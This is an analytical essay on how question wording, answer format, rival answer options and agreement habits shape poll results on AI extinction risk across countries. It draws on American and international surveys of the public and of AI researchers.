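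The remaining 97 of the 815 participants instead read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. For safety testing, the data were about 37 times more probable if reading the articles had an effect than if it had none. Agreement that humans could lose control did not clearly change.

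Hou and colleagues compared this last group only with its own earlier answers, not with a similar group that read something neutral. They also used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set was slightly harder to agree with, it could have hidden a real increase in worry. The paper is therefore good evidence that humanlike phrasing has no large immediate effect on English-speaking Americans, but weak evidence about whether frightening articles make people expect a loss of control.

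The experiment by Hou and colleagues also bears on the Chinese verb *脱离* ("break away from"), which makes an AI sound like an escaping prisoner. Humanlike language in an article shown before the questions barely changed people's responses, so a single vivid verb may not either. But the verb would appear in the question itself, where it helps define the event, and Hou and colleagues asked the same questions after both kinds of article, so they didn't test the effect of changing a question's wording.

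### American polls that were not experiments

Between October 2025 and September 2026, pollsters asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity in several different ways. They did so in separate polls, not in a controlled wording experiment. The first, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), asked 1,770 adults how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Result |
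|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will escape human control | 63% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
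| YouGov | Published September 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The 2025 figures look less alarming alongside the other predictions in the same set of questions. While 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have said both were likely. The poll also found that 60% expected AI to help with problems like curing cancer. Between 53% and 64% of respondents rated each of the five predictions likely, whether it was hopeful or alarming. The poll offered no "not sure" option here, though 13% had chosen it one question earlier. Some of the 53% were probably people with no firm view who leaned towards "somewhat likely".

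Another 2026 poll suggests the same. The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought humanity likely to go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure, although both polls asked about likelihood. Public worry grew between 2025 and 2026, so The Argument's later poll should have produced the higher number if nothing else had changed. But the wording ("go extinct" rather than "destroy"), the surrounding questions and the population all differed. These differences, and possibly others, could each have contributed to the 26-point gap, and their effects can't be separated using the two results alone.

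Comparing separate polls is a weak way to test wording, because results can differ even when the question stays the same. Support for a pause fell eight points between YouGov's two April 2023 polls, which used the same wording. A gap of that size between two polls with different wordings is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the wording mattered.

Comparisons between polls can still suggest what to test. The September Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could" and "potentially" are both hedges, and a threat need not succeed. Someone who gives extinction a chance of one in a thousand can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about that. Public First, according to press reports, asked how large the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives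 the top two answers as "almost certain" and "significant". Together they add up to 37%, close to the 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents who were *very* concerned. Perhaps the two polls found much the same group of seriously worried people and differed mainly in how many mildly worried ones they counted.

A forced choice also makes concern about autonomous AI look less widespread. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm. These results are compatible, because people can worry about both but worry more about human misuse.

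The Yahoo/YouGov poll also contains a proper split-sample experiment, though on another subject. A random half of respondents read a neutral description of the demolition of the White House's East Wing. The other half read the same description plus President Trump's promise that the building would be "more beautiful than ever". Approval was 26% in both halves, because Americans already had opinions about Trump's building plans. Opinions about AI extinction risk are probably less settled, so wording may affect them more.

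### A stable direction and unstable sizes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) makes the best recent case that wording hardly matters. Roser compared five American surveys that used random samples and asked about AI in different ways, and found more negative than positive views in every one. He left out polls from panels that anyone can join, such as YouGov's, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew Research Center got 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

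The direction of opinion looks secure, but its strength depends heavily on the question. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The negative shares are almost equal, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. People who consider AI useful on balance may well choose that answer rather than say they are more excited than concerned.

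Roser also reports that Pew's ratio of negative to positive views rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Pew changed its question in between. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition, which the later version lacks. The Oxford experiment with "AI" and "robots" makes it unlikely that a change of label caused such a large shift, but Pew reports the figures as one trend, and readers have to assume that the two questions are comparable.

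Of the pollsters Roser cites, only Quinnipiac supplied a result about human survival. He writes that 73% "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten it, but the question measured concern. His comparison therefore supports a claim about general attitudes to AI, and gives little evidence about whether an extinction figure would change if the question were worded differently.

Even when different wordings give results in the same direction, that is not enough to compare countries. In all six countries that Public First polled, a majority saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. Spain and France differ in the size of that majority, which changes with the question. The gaps between groups can also change. American polls from 2026 illustrate this, because several pollsters published separate results for the left and the right.

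| What people said | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 points |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Public First, September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, September) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 points |
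| AI's risks are "very serious" (Economist/YouGov, September) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 points |

The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The table is not an experiment, because the rows come from separate polls and liberals, Democrats and Harris voters are slightly different groups. Still, a reader could conclude from the first row that AI hardly divides Americans by party, and from the last that it divides them sharply, although the same side is more worried in every row. Two countries might likewise keep their order under every wording while the gap between them tripled. Where countries start only a point or two apart, as France and the United States did, the order could also change.

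When pollsters changed only a label or an introduction, the public's answers moved by at most four points, which could be due to chance. This supports the view that answers are robust to wording. The experiments give more support to the view that framing matters when the new wording describes a different event, as when AI researchers were asked about a loss of control instead of AI advances in general. A translation of "extinction" could be either kind of change. Spanish *extinción* changes little, but the choice in German between *Aussterben* (dying out) and *Ausrottung* (extermination) changes what happens to humanity and who is to blame.

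Testing such a choice takes more people than most polls interview. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* between two versions, a pollster needs about this many people for each:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (2.8 / d)²

With *p* near one half and a difference of four points, that comes to 2,450 people per version. A six-point difference is much easier to detect. Public First interviewed 2,064 Americans. If it had given half of them the wording "destroy humanity" and the other half "cause human extinction", it would have had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a six-point effect with no extra interviews.

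## How the form of the answer changes the result

In April 2023, three organisations asked Americans about AI and human extinction, and the share who gave a worried answer ranged from 4% to 46%. The questions were worded somewhat differently, but the form of the answer differed much more. Some respondents wrote their own answer, some chose from a list, and others rated AI on a scale.

An open item, which people answer in their own words, records what comes to mind. A list item, where people can choose only a few dangers, records whether they rank AI high enough to choose it. A single-risk item records what they think of AI alone. In a fourth format, people give a probability as a number, which needs no translation, but few people are used to thinking about extinction in percentages.

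The table compares American results by format. The written answers come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) ("xrisk" means existential risk). The research group Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause and set the 50-year limit. The other figures come from YouGov, including one from its October 2025 poll for Yahoo, which asked about AI destroying humanity.

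| What respondents did | April 2023 | June to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote down three possible causes of extinction | 12% named AI | 24% named AI |
| Chose the single likeliest cause | 4% chose AI | – |
| Chose up to three of the likeliest causes | – | 16% chose AI |
| Rated how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely | – |
| Rated how likely it is, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely | 53% likely |
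| Rated their concern | 46% concerned | 43% concerned |

Two of these figures come from the same 2,444 people, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference between them. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but only 4% chose it as the likeliest cause. At least 18% of the sample therefore thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely but did not choose AI when they could name only one cause. These answers are consistent because someone can give AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 30% chance.

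### What comes to mind

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It recruits 300 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and counts how many mention AI, "robots" or "computers". In December 2022, 7% did. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. Chance would usually produce a difference of no more than seven points between two samples of this size, so the last rise, of ten points, is probably real, at least among people who use Prolific. The Observatory trusts the trend more than the 34%, because some participants did not take the questions seriously.

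The measure counts everyone who names AI as "aware" of the risk, but people can know the argument and still think three other dangers are likelier. Readers made this objection to an earlier post by the Existential Risk Observatory, and the author replied that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. British answers suggest that this reply does not resolve the problem. Elsey and Moss (2024) put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults in *British public perception of existential risks*, and about nine in ten gave three different causes. People can name three causes without having worried about any of them, and each answer they use on another danger, such as asteroids, leaves one fewer for AI. The 34% therefore probably underestimates how many participants have heard that AI might end humanity.

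In the British survey's open question, 9% named AI, whereas about 17% had chosen it from YouGov's list in 2023. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it in the open question and 38% choosing it from the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that AI's figure was lower in the open question because people may not think of the danger until a pollster mentions it, or may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

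The American poll of April 2023 provides weak evidence for the second reason. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population would call AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they hesitate to admit. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer themselves. But people may instead overestimate how worried others are.

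The number of answers each respondent gives also affects the comparison. Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three causes, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. AI therefore made up about 3% of all the causes people wrote down, but more than 8% of those they chose from the list. Listing AI as an option seems to have had a larger effect than the difference between 9% and 17% suggests.

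In the United States in 2025, the open question gave a higher figure than the list. In December, 24% of respondents wrote down AI, but in August only 16% had chosen it from YouGov's list. If Americans filled in the open question's three lines as reliably as the British did, AI made up about 8% of all the causes given in each poll, and the whole difference could come from how many causes each person gave. The British list figure was nearly double the open one, while the American list figure was a third lower, so pollsters can't convert an open result into a list result with a fixed correction.

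Open answers also have to be sorted into categories, and the breadth of those categories can change which danger ranks first. Elsey and Moss had an OpenAI model categorize each answer, then checked the results by hand. Climate change was the largest single category, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. But when they combined those weapons with war in general, 75% had named one or the other, and the combined category came first.

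In a multi-country poll, an open-ended question moves part of the translation problem from the wording of the question to the coding of the answers. The Observatory counts "computers" as AI but not "technology". A Spanish coder would have to decide whether *las máquinas*, "the machines", counts, and a German coder would have to decide the same about *Technik*, which can mean technology or machinery. If they decide differently, the poll will show a difference between the two countries that comes from the coding.

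The Observatory also asked its open-ended question in the Netherlands. About 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, compared with 7% of Americans in the first survey, according to Elsey and Moss. If the Dutch sample was as small as the American one, chance alone could explain the gap.

### Competing with other dangers

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans chose AI from a list as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Seven weeks earlier, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, including 16% who were very concerned. Each poll sampled just over 1,100 adult citizens from the same panel and used the same weighting targets, so the format and wording probably account for most of the gap. The two 16% figures come from different polls, so they don't show that the people who were very concerned would also choose AI from the list.

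The limit of three choices explains only part of the gap. The shares for all the causes on the YouGov list add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents said they did not know, so those who answered chose about 2.3 causes each on average. At least a third of them must have chosen fewer than three. Many people could therefore have added AI without dropping another cause, but didn't. The question asked for the *most likely* causes, and someone may be concerned about AI without thinking it is one of them.

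The fewer dangers people can choose, the further AI falls behind nuclear war. When YouGov had Americans rate each cause separately in 2023, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 70% thought so of nuclear weapons, so AI's figure was over 60% of the nuclear one. This ratio was 29% in the 2025 list, where people could choose up to three causes, and about 10% in the Rethink Priorities poll, where they could choose only one.

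Competition between answers can also change which group looks more worried about AI. In the 2025 list, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats chose climate change, so far more Democrats had one fewer choice left for AI. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the most likely cause. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI most often, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this may be because so few of them had named climate change. These differences are small, and the one in the 2025 list could be due to chance, but in each case the right-leaning group chose AI more often.

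On single-risk questions from September 2026, including YouGov's, the American left was more worried than the right. Part of the reversal is due to liberals becoming more concerned since 2023. But even in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were only three points apart on concern, Republicans chose AI as the most likely cause twice as often as Democrats.

A war can have the same effect as a partisan difference over climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war as a cause rose by 18 percentage points. People who had chosen fewer than three causes could add it to their answer, but those who had chosen three had to drop one. Someone whose third choice was AI would probably drop AI, even though her view of it hadn't changed.

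The British figures neither demonstrate this effect nor rule it out. YouGov reported that the shares for other causes were "effectively unchanged", with climate change going from 42% to 41%. But if all 18 points had come from ten other causes, each would have lost less than two points on average, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect reliably. On a separate question, where the options did not compete with each other, support for a contingency plan for nuclear war rose by only eight points, to 87%.

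### Two countries with the same view of AI

Suppose that people in countries A and B hold identical opinions about AI, but B borders a country at war. In both countries, 60% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Among causes of extinction other than war, 8% of people in each country rank AI first or second, and 16% rank it third. Everyone uses all three choices in the list item, and fear of war is unrelated to views of AI.

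Someone who ranks AI first or second among the other dangers still has room for it after adding war. Someone who ranks it third keeps it only if she does not put war above it. The share choosing AI is therefore:

list share = *s* + *t* × (1 − *w*)

Here *s* is the share of respondents who rank AI first or second among the other dangers, *t* is the share who rank it third, and *w* is the share who rank war above AI.

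| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank AI first or second, leaving war aside (*s*) | 8% | 8% |
| Rank AI third, leaving war aside (*t*) | 16% | 16% |
| Put war above AI (*w*) | 40% | 70% |
| Choose AI in the list item | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| See at least a moderate risk in the single-risk item | 60% | 60% |

A journalist using the list item would report that people in country A are over a third more likely to fear AI. The single-risk item would show no difference between the countries, unless living near a war makes people more pessimistic in general.

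The effect in a real poll depends on how much the rival fears differ between countries. Across the nine countries that YouGov polled in 2025, the share choosing nuclear war varied by 12 points. If 16% had AI as their third choice, as in the example, a 12-point difference in *w* would move AI's share by about two points. The actual spread in AI's share was seven points. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids compete for the same places, so the total effect could be larger. The American results fit the pattern, because AI's share was at the top of the nine-country range and nuclear war's was near the bottom, but one country is weak evidence. YouGov could estimate the effect from its existing data by counting, in each country, the people who used all three choices without choosing AI.

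### Which answers count as worry

Questions about a single risk avoid competition between risks, but their results depend on the answer options. In Public First's question, four of the five answers were degrees of risk, and 78% of Americans chose one of those four, according to Sputnik.

Depending on the cut-off, a reporter could accurately write that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 37% see a significant risk or worse, that 63% see at least a moderate risk, or that 78% see some risk. Most reports used the 63% figure and so counted the middle of the five answers as a sign of alarm, even for anyone who chose it because they had no strong view.

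Merging the top three answers also hides differences between countries. Suppose 5% of people in another country said "almost certain", 15% "significant" and 43% "moderate". The total would also be 63%, although only about half as many people there would have chosen one of the two strongest answers.

The translation of an answer that isn't counted as worry can still change the share of people counted as worried. In the Russian report on the six-country results, the option below "moderate" is "very low", which leaves no option for people who think the risk is low but not very low. Some of them will choose "moderate" and be counted in the majority. In Sputnik's Chinese version, the same option covers any risk that is "not large", so it would suit these people. If a tenth of a country's respondents think the risk is low, and half of them choose "moderate" under one translation but none do under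 the other, the headline figure will differ by five points.

No set of options is perfectly neutral, because risk starts at zero and has no natural midpoint. Pollsters can address this by publishing the share of respondents who chose each option in every country, and by giving half of each national sample a scale with more steps at the low end. If Spain stays below France on both scales, the options did not create the gap.

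### Asking for a number

The result of a poll that asks for a percentage can depend on which summary is reported, even though percentages seem to avoid the problem of translating labels, since 10% means the same in German and Spanish. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction before 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%, according to Elsey and Moss. One journalist could report that Americans typically see a 1% chance, and another that half of them see at least a 15% chance.

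How people enter their estimate also matters. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%.

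Overall, the average answer was 24% and the median 11%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who ran the survey with AI Impacts, suggests that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the buttons lowered answers, whereas Public First's scale may raise them by offering several degrees of risk above "very low".

Some of the difference may come from how the ranges were converted to numbers. When AI Impacts calculated how far people changed their answers, it treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range. For 5–25% that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, so someone who meant 20% would be counted as 11%. If AI Impacts converted the first answers in the same way, the buttons would have produced lower numbers even if all three groups held identical views.

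The test was small, and its organisers call it "scrappy". If the groups were equal, each format had fewer than 170 people in the main round. Respondents' estimates were also unstable. After reading an argument about AI risk, 20% gave a higher estimate, 15% a lower one and 65% the same one. Changes were most common with the slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. In one of the four rounds, a participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then lowered his estimate from 26% to zero. A control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music, was rated third most compelling.

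The Existential Risk Observatory has also asked for probabilities, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk. It prefers the open-ended question for that reason, although trends under the two methods were usually similar. An interviewer can't offer a slider over the telephone, so a pollster who telephones people in Japan and surveys Americans online would have to use the same plain request for a number in both countries to compare the two.

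### AI researchers asked in two ways

Specialists' answers also depend on the format. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers for the probability of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and the median answer was 5%. In mid-2024 a team at University College London instead asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, which were sorted by hand, concerned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

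O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and argue that asking experts for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Their method does capture views that a probability question cannot. About 5% of the answers were about hype, for example, and one researcher volunteered that he was not worried about rogue superintelligence, only about what people do with much less intelligent systems.

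The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, think large-scale misinformation almost certain, and name misinformation. The open question allowed only one worry, so respondents could not list a second, and even the most common worry got barely a tenth of the answers. Still, anyone who believed there was a 5% chance of everyone dying, and weighed dangers by their severity, would have trouble putting misinformation first. Perhaps many researchers do not weigh dangers that way, or some who enter 5% in a closed survey do not hold the belief very firmly. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions, with the open one first.

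The ranking also depends on the categories. The team used 51 codes and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Combined, the three would make up 8.4% and rank fourth instead of sixteenth, assuming no answer had more than one of these codes. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group was worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

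In the London survey, the same researchers could also choose several harms from a list. The use of personal data without consent was among their top three choices, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy when they had to write down a single worry.

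## Agreeing by habit and using scales differently

People who have no clear view on a survey question can answer out of habit. Some agree with almost any statement, which researchers call acquiescence or yea-saying. Others disagree with almost anything, choose the ends of a scale, or stay near its middle. Researchers call these habits response styles. When a style is more common in one country than in another, it distorts the comparison between them.

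### Why people agree with statements

Politeness is one likely cause of habitual agreement, because disagreeing with a statement can feel like contradicting whoever wrote it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions this deference to the questionnaire's supposed authority and cites psychologist Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%.

People also agree by habit to save effort. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes an account in which people first accept a statement to understand it, and only then reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so people who lack the ability or motivation skip it and answer "agree". If so, a long statement about an unfamiliar danger should draw more habitual agreement than a short one about the price of bread.

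*Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites two research teams that found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face, and another researcher who found no difference between telephone, face-to-face and postal surveys. If politeness towards the interviewer were the main cause of acquiescence, people should agree most face to face, so these studies don't support that explanation. Perhaps people on the telephone have less time to think a statement over.

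People also tend to say "yes" when there is no statement to agree with. Conrad et al., in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, studied interviews in which researchers ask people how they understood a survey question. People who got neutral follow-up questions volunteered alternative interpretations over four times as often as people who got leading ones, which seemed to encourage them to confirm whatever the interviewer suggested. A pollster who wants to know whether Germans think of their jobs when they read *existenzielle Bedrohung* should therefore ask what came to mind, without mentioning jobs.

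*Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?* (2008) used the World Values Survey and found that both styles were more common among older and less educated people. In *Acquiescence response styles*, Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017) analysed almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. They found that national differences in corruption and collectivism (how strongly people identify with groups such as the family) explained 15% of the variance in acquiescence. Education and conservatism explained part of the differences within countries.

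### Where the habits are common

The best-known comparison is Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries, summarised in Harzing (2017), *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* Of the 26 groups, Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. Northern and western Europeans agreed less than southern Europeans and most Latin Americans, with the French in between. Chinese respondents avoided the ends of the scale and favoured the middle, while Indians and Malaysians mostly did the reverse. Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, so a single national rate can hide large differences within a country.

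These habits are fairly stable from survey to survey. Smith (2004) compared estimates of acquiescence from seven large surveys with different questions and samples, each covering at least 34 nations. In six of them, largely the same nations acquiesced most. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues report in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that national differences from different studies correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. Countries' rates in one survey therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in another, which is too little to correct a particular country's figure with confidence.

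Researchers can't work out a country's rate of acquiescence, or agreeing by habit, from its culture either. Johnson et al. (2005) found less acquiescence in countries where people accept large inequalities of power, but Harzing found more. Johnson et al. also found less in countries where people dislike uncertainty, while Smith found more, at least for questions about the respondents themselves. Johnson et al. had acquiescence measures for only ten nations, which may explain some of the conflict.

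The form of a question can change who agrees by habit. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that, on agree-or-disagree questions, this habit was strongest in cultures that value harmony and openness to influence. When respondents instead read descriptions of people and rated how similar they were to themselves, it was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style change with the question format. A correction for response style borrowed from a survey about family values could therefore make a poll about AI less accurate.

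The most consistent finding is that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of the scale. *Lost in translation?*, by Courtright and Pashupati for the market-research company Research Now, analysed the answers of 20,000 people in ten countries. Brazilians and Mexicans gave extreme answers most often, followed by people in India, Russia and China. The Japanese gave them least often and chose the middle most often. China's high ranking conflicts with Harzing's result. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), 128 Japanese, 98 Argentine and 105 Italian participants each gave 36 ratings on a five-point scale. The Japanese used the two end points for 26% of their ratings, and the Argentines and Italians for 48%.

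The music study also shows how easily researchers can mistake one response style for another. It measures acquiescence by the average rating, which was 2.70 for the Japanese and about 1.98 for the Argentines and Italians. All three averages are below the middle of the scale, so the Argentines and Italians must often have chosen the lowest ratings. The Japanese average could be higher simply because they avoided "1", even if they were no readier to agree.

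### How a habit creates a false gap

Suppose a share *a* of respondents agrees with any statement, and everyone else answers sincerely. If *p* is the share who really agree, then:

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

The table applies this to a statement and its reverse in two countries. In each country, 40% of people really agree with the statement and the other 60% agree with its reverse.

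| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Really agree (*p*) | 40% | 40% |
| Agree with anything (*a*) | 10% | 30% |
| Agree with the statement in the poll | 46% | 58% |
| Agree with the reversed statement | 64% | 72% |
| Sum of the two agreement rates | 110% | 130% |

A newspaper would report a 12-point difference between two countries with identical views. When real opinion is the same, the false gap equals (1 − *p*) times the difference in *a*, where *p* is the share of people who really agree and *a* is the share who would agree with any statement out of habit. The false gap is therefore largest for opinions that few people hold. If 90% really agreed in both countries, the same habits would create a gap of only two points.

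The reversed statement reveals the habit because the yea-sayers agree with both versions:

[*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*] + [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)] = 1 + *a*

The sum therefore exceeds 100% by *a*. The pollster can then calculate *p* as (observed agreement − *a*) / (1 − *a*), which gives 40% in both countries.

This works only if people who agree by habit hold the same mix of real opinions as everyone else, and if everyone else has an opinion and reports it. The reversed statement must also mean the exact opposite of the original and draw just as much habitual agreement. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls assumptions of this kind improbable, partly because a reversed statement often contains a "not", which may change how people respond to it.

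The model also leaves out people who say no to everything. If they make up a share *d*, the sum becomes 1 + *a* − *d*. If a country had equal numbers of both types, the two rates would add up to 100% and the pollster would detect neither habit. This could easily matter in Japan, given how often Harzing's respondents there disagreed.

### Nervous and excited in 32 countries

In March and April 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, and whether they agreed that these make them excited. Across countries, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. If a habit of agreeing determined the answers, the correlation should be positive, because countries high on one statement would also be high on the other.

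In six English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States), between 62% and 67% of respondents were nervous and at most 43% were excited, which lowers the correlation. Among the other 26 countries the correlation is about +0.29, which could still be due to chance. However, some countries score high on both nervousness and excitement, and Ipsos also included two statements about trust that are hard to reconcile.

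| Agree, % | AI makes me nervous | AI makes me excited | Sum | "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work" | "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 63 | 79 | 142 | 63 | 67 | 130 |
| Thailand | 61 | 77 | 138 | 46 | 68 | 114 |
| China | 40 | 83 | 123 | 52 | 79 | 131 |
| Spain | 52 | 47 | 99 | 38 | 60 | 98 |
| United States | 64 | 33 | 97 | 23 | 49 | 72 |
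| France | 49 | 33 | 82 | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Germany | 41 | 37 | 78 | 15 | 54 | 69 |
| Japan | 31 | 47 | 78 | 24 | 55 | 79 |
| Israel | 30 | 39 | 69 | 27 | 71 | 98 |

At least 42% of Indians must have said they were both nervous and excited. In Israel, at least 18% denied being either. Nervousness and excitement are not opposites, so these figures don't directly reveal *a*, the share of people who agree out of habit. Treating them as opposites would make that share negative in 17 of the 32 countries, including Germany, at minus 22%.

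Ipsos interprets the overlap as real ambivalence, often "the same people feeling both emotions". This is plausible, since a young programmer may enjoy using AI and fear that it will take her job. The results by age also support this interpretation, because people under 35 were both the most nervous (52%) and the most excited (56%), whereas the World Values Survey found more agreeing by habit among older people. The samples in India, China and Thailand were also more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, which should have reduced agreeing by habit there.

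Answers to the statements about trust suggest that some respondents agree by habit. At least 31% of Chinese and 30% of Indian respondents agreed both that they trust AI too much to check its work and that they don't always trust it. Someone might trust it with spelling but not with medicine, but this seems unlikely to be true of so many people. Across all 32 countries, the sums for the two pairs of statements have a correlation of about 0.72, so publics that agreed with both statements in one pair tended to do so in the other. But a country with many AI users would also have more people who can truthfully say they "use them anyway", so habit may not explain all of the correlation.

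The model limits how much habit can explain. Anyone who agrees with everything agrees with each statement, so *a* can't exceed a country's lowest agreement rate, which is 63% in India, 40% in China and 15% in Germany. If Indians and Chinese were really no more excited than Germans, *a* would have to be at least 67% in India and 73% in China. Both figures exceed the maximum for that country, so the large gaps in excitement must be partly real, unless translation or sampling created them.

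Ipsos also asked whether AI would make the national economy better, worse or neither, a question that gives respondents no statement to agree with. In China 77% expected improvement, as did 65% in India, compared with 21% in Germany. This is further evidence that the optimism is real.

The gap in nervousness between India and Germany is much less certain. It would disappear if 37% of Indians and no Germans agreed by habit. If the shares were 30% and 5%, real nervousness would be 47% in India and 38% in Germany, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to nine. Agreeing by habit may also hide a difference between China and Germany, whose published figures are a point apart. If the Chinese agree by habit more often than Germans do, they are really less nervous.

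The published percentages can't separate acquiescence from ambivalence any further. Ipsos could use the individual answers to count how many people in each country agreed with every statement. It could also give a random half of each sample the statement that AI products do *not* make them nervous.

### Extinction as a statement to agree with

Several American surveys have asked people whether they agree or disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after a Harvard event in 2026, 93% agreed before it and 96% agreed after.

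The sentence makes it easy to agree out of habit. It presents only one side, mentions no drawbacks, and asks people to approve of preventing a catastrophe, which few would want to oppose. It is also long, and many respondents will not have considered the subject before. Those who have stopped concentrating by the phrase "societal-scale risks" can still tell that agreeing is the respectable answer.

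A majority of the American voters would probably still agree after a correction for habitual agreement. If 10% agreed by habit, real agreement was 67%, and if 30% did, it was 57%. The correction would lower the figure to the undergraduates' 40% only if half of all voters agreed with any statement. The undergraduates must therefore have differed from the voters in some other way too, or perhaps the year between the surveys made a difference.

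Comparisons between countries are more easily distorted. If half the public really agreed in each of two countries, but 5% agreed by habit in one and 25% in the other, the poll would show 52.5% and 62.5% agreeing. That false 10-point gap is as wide as the range across the six countries in Public First's poll.

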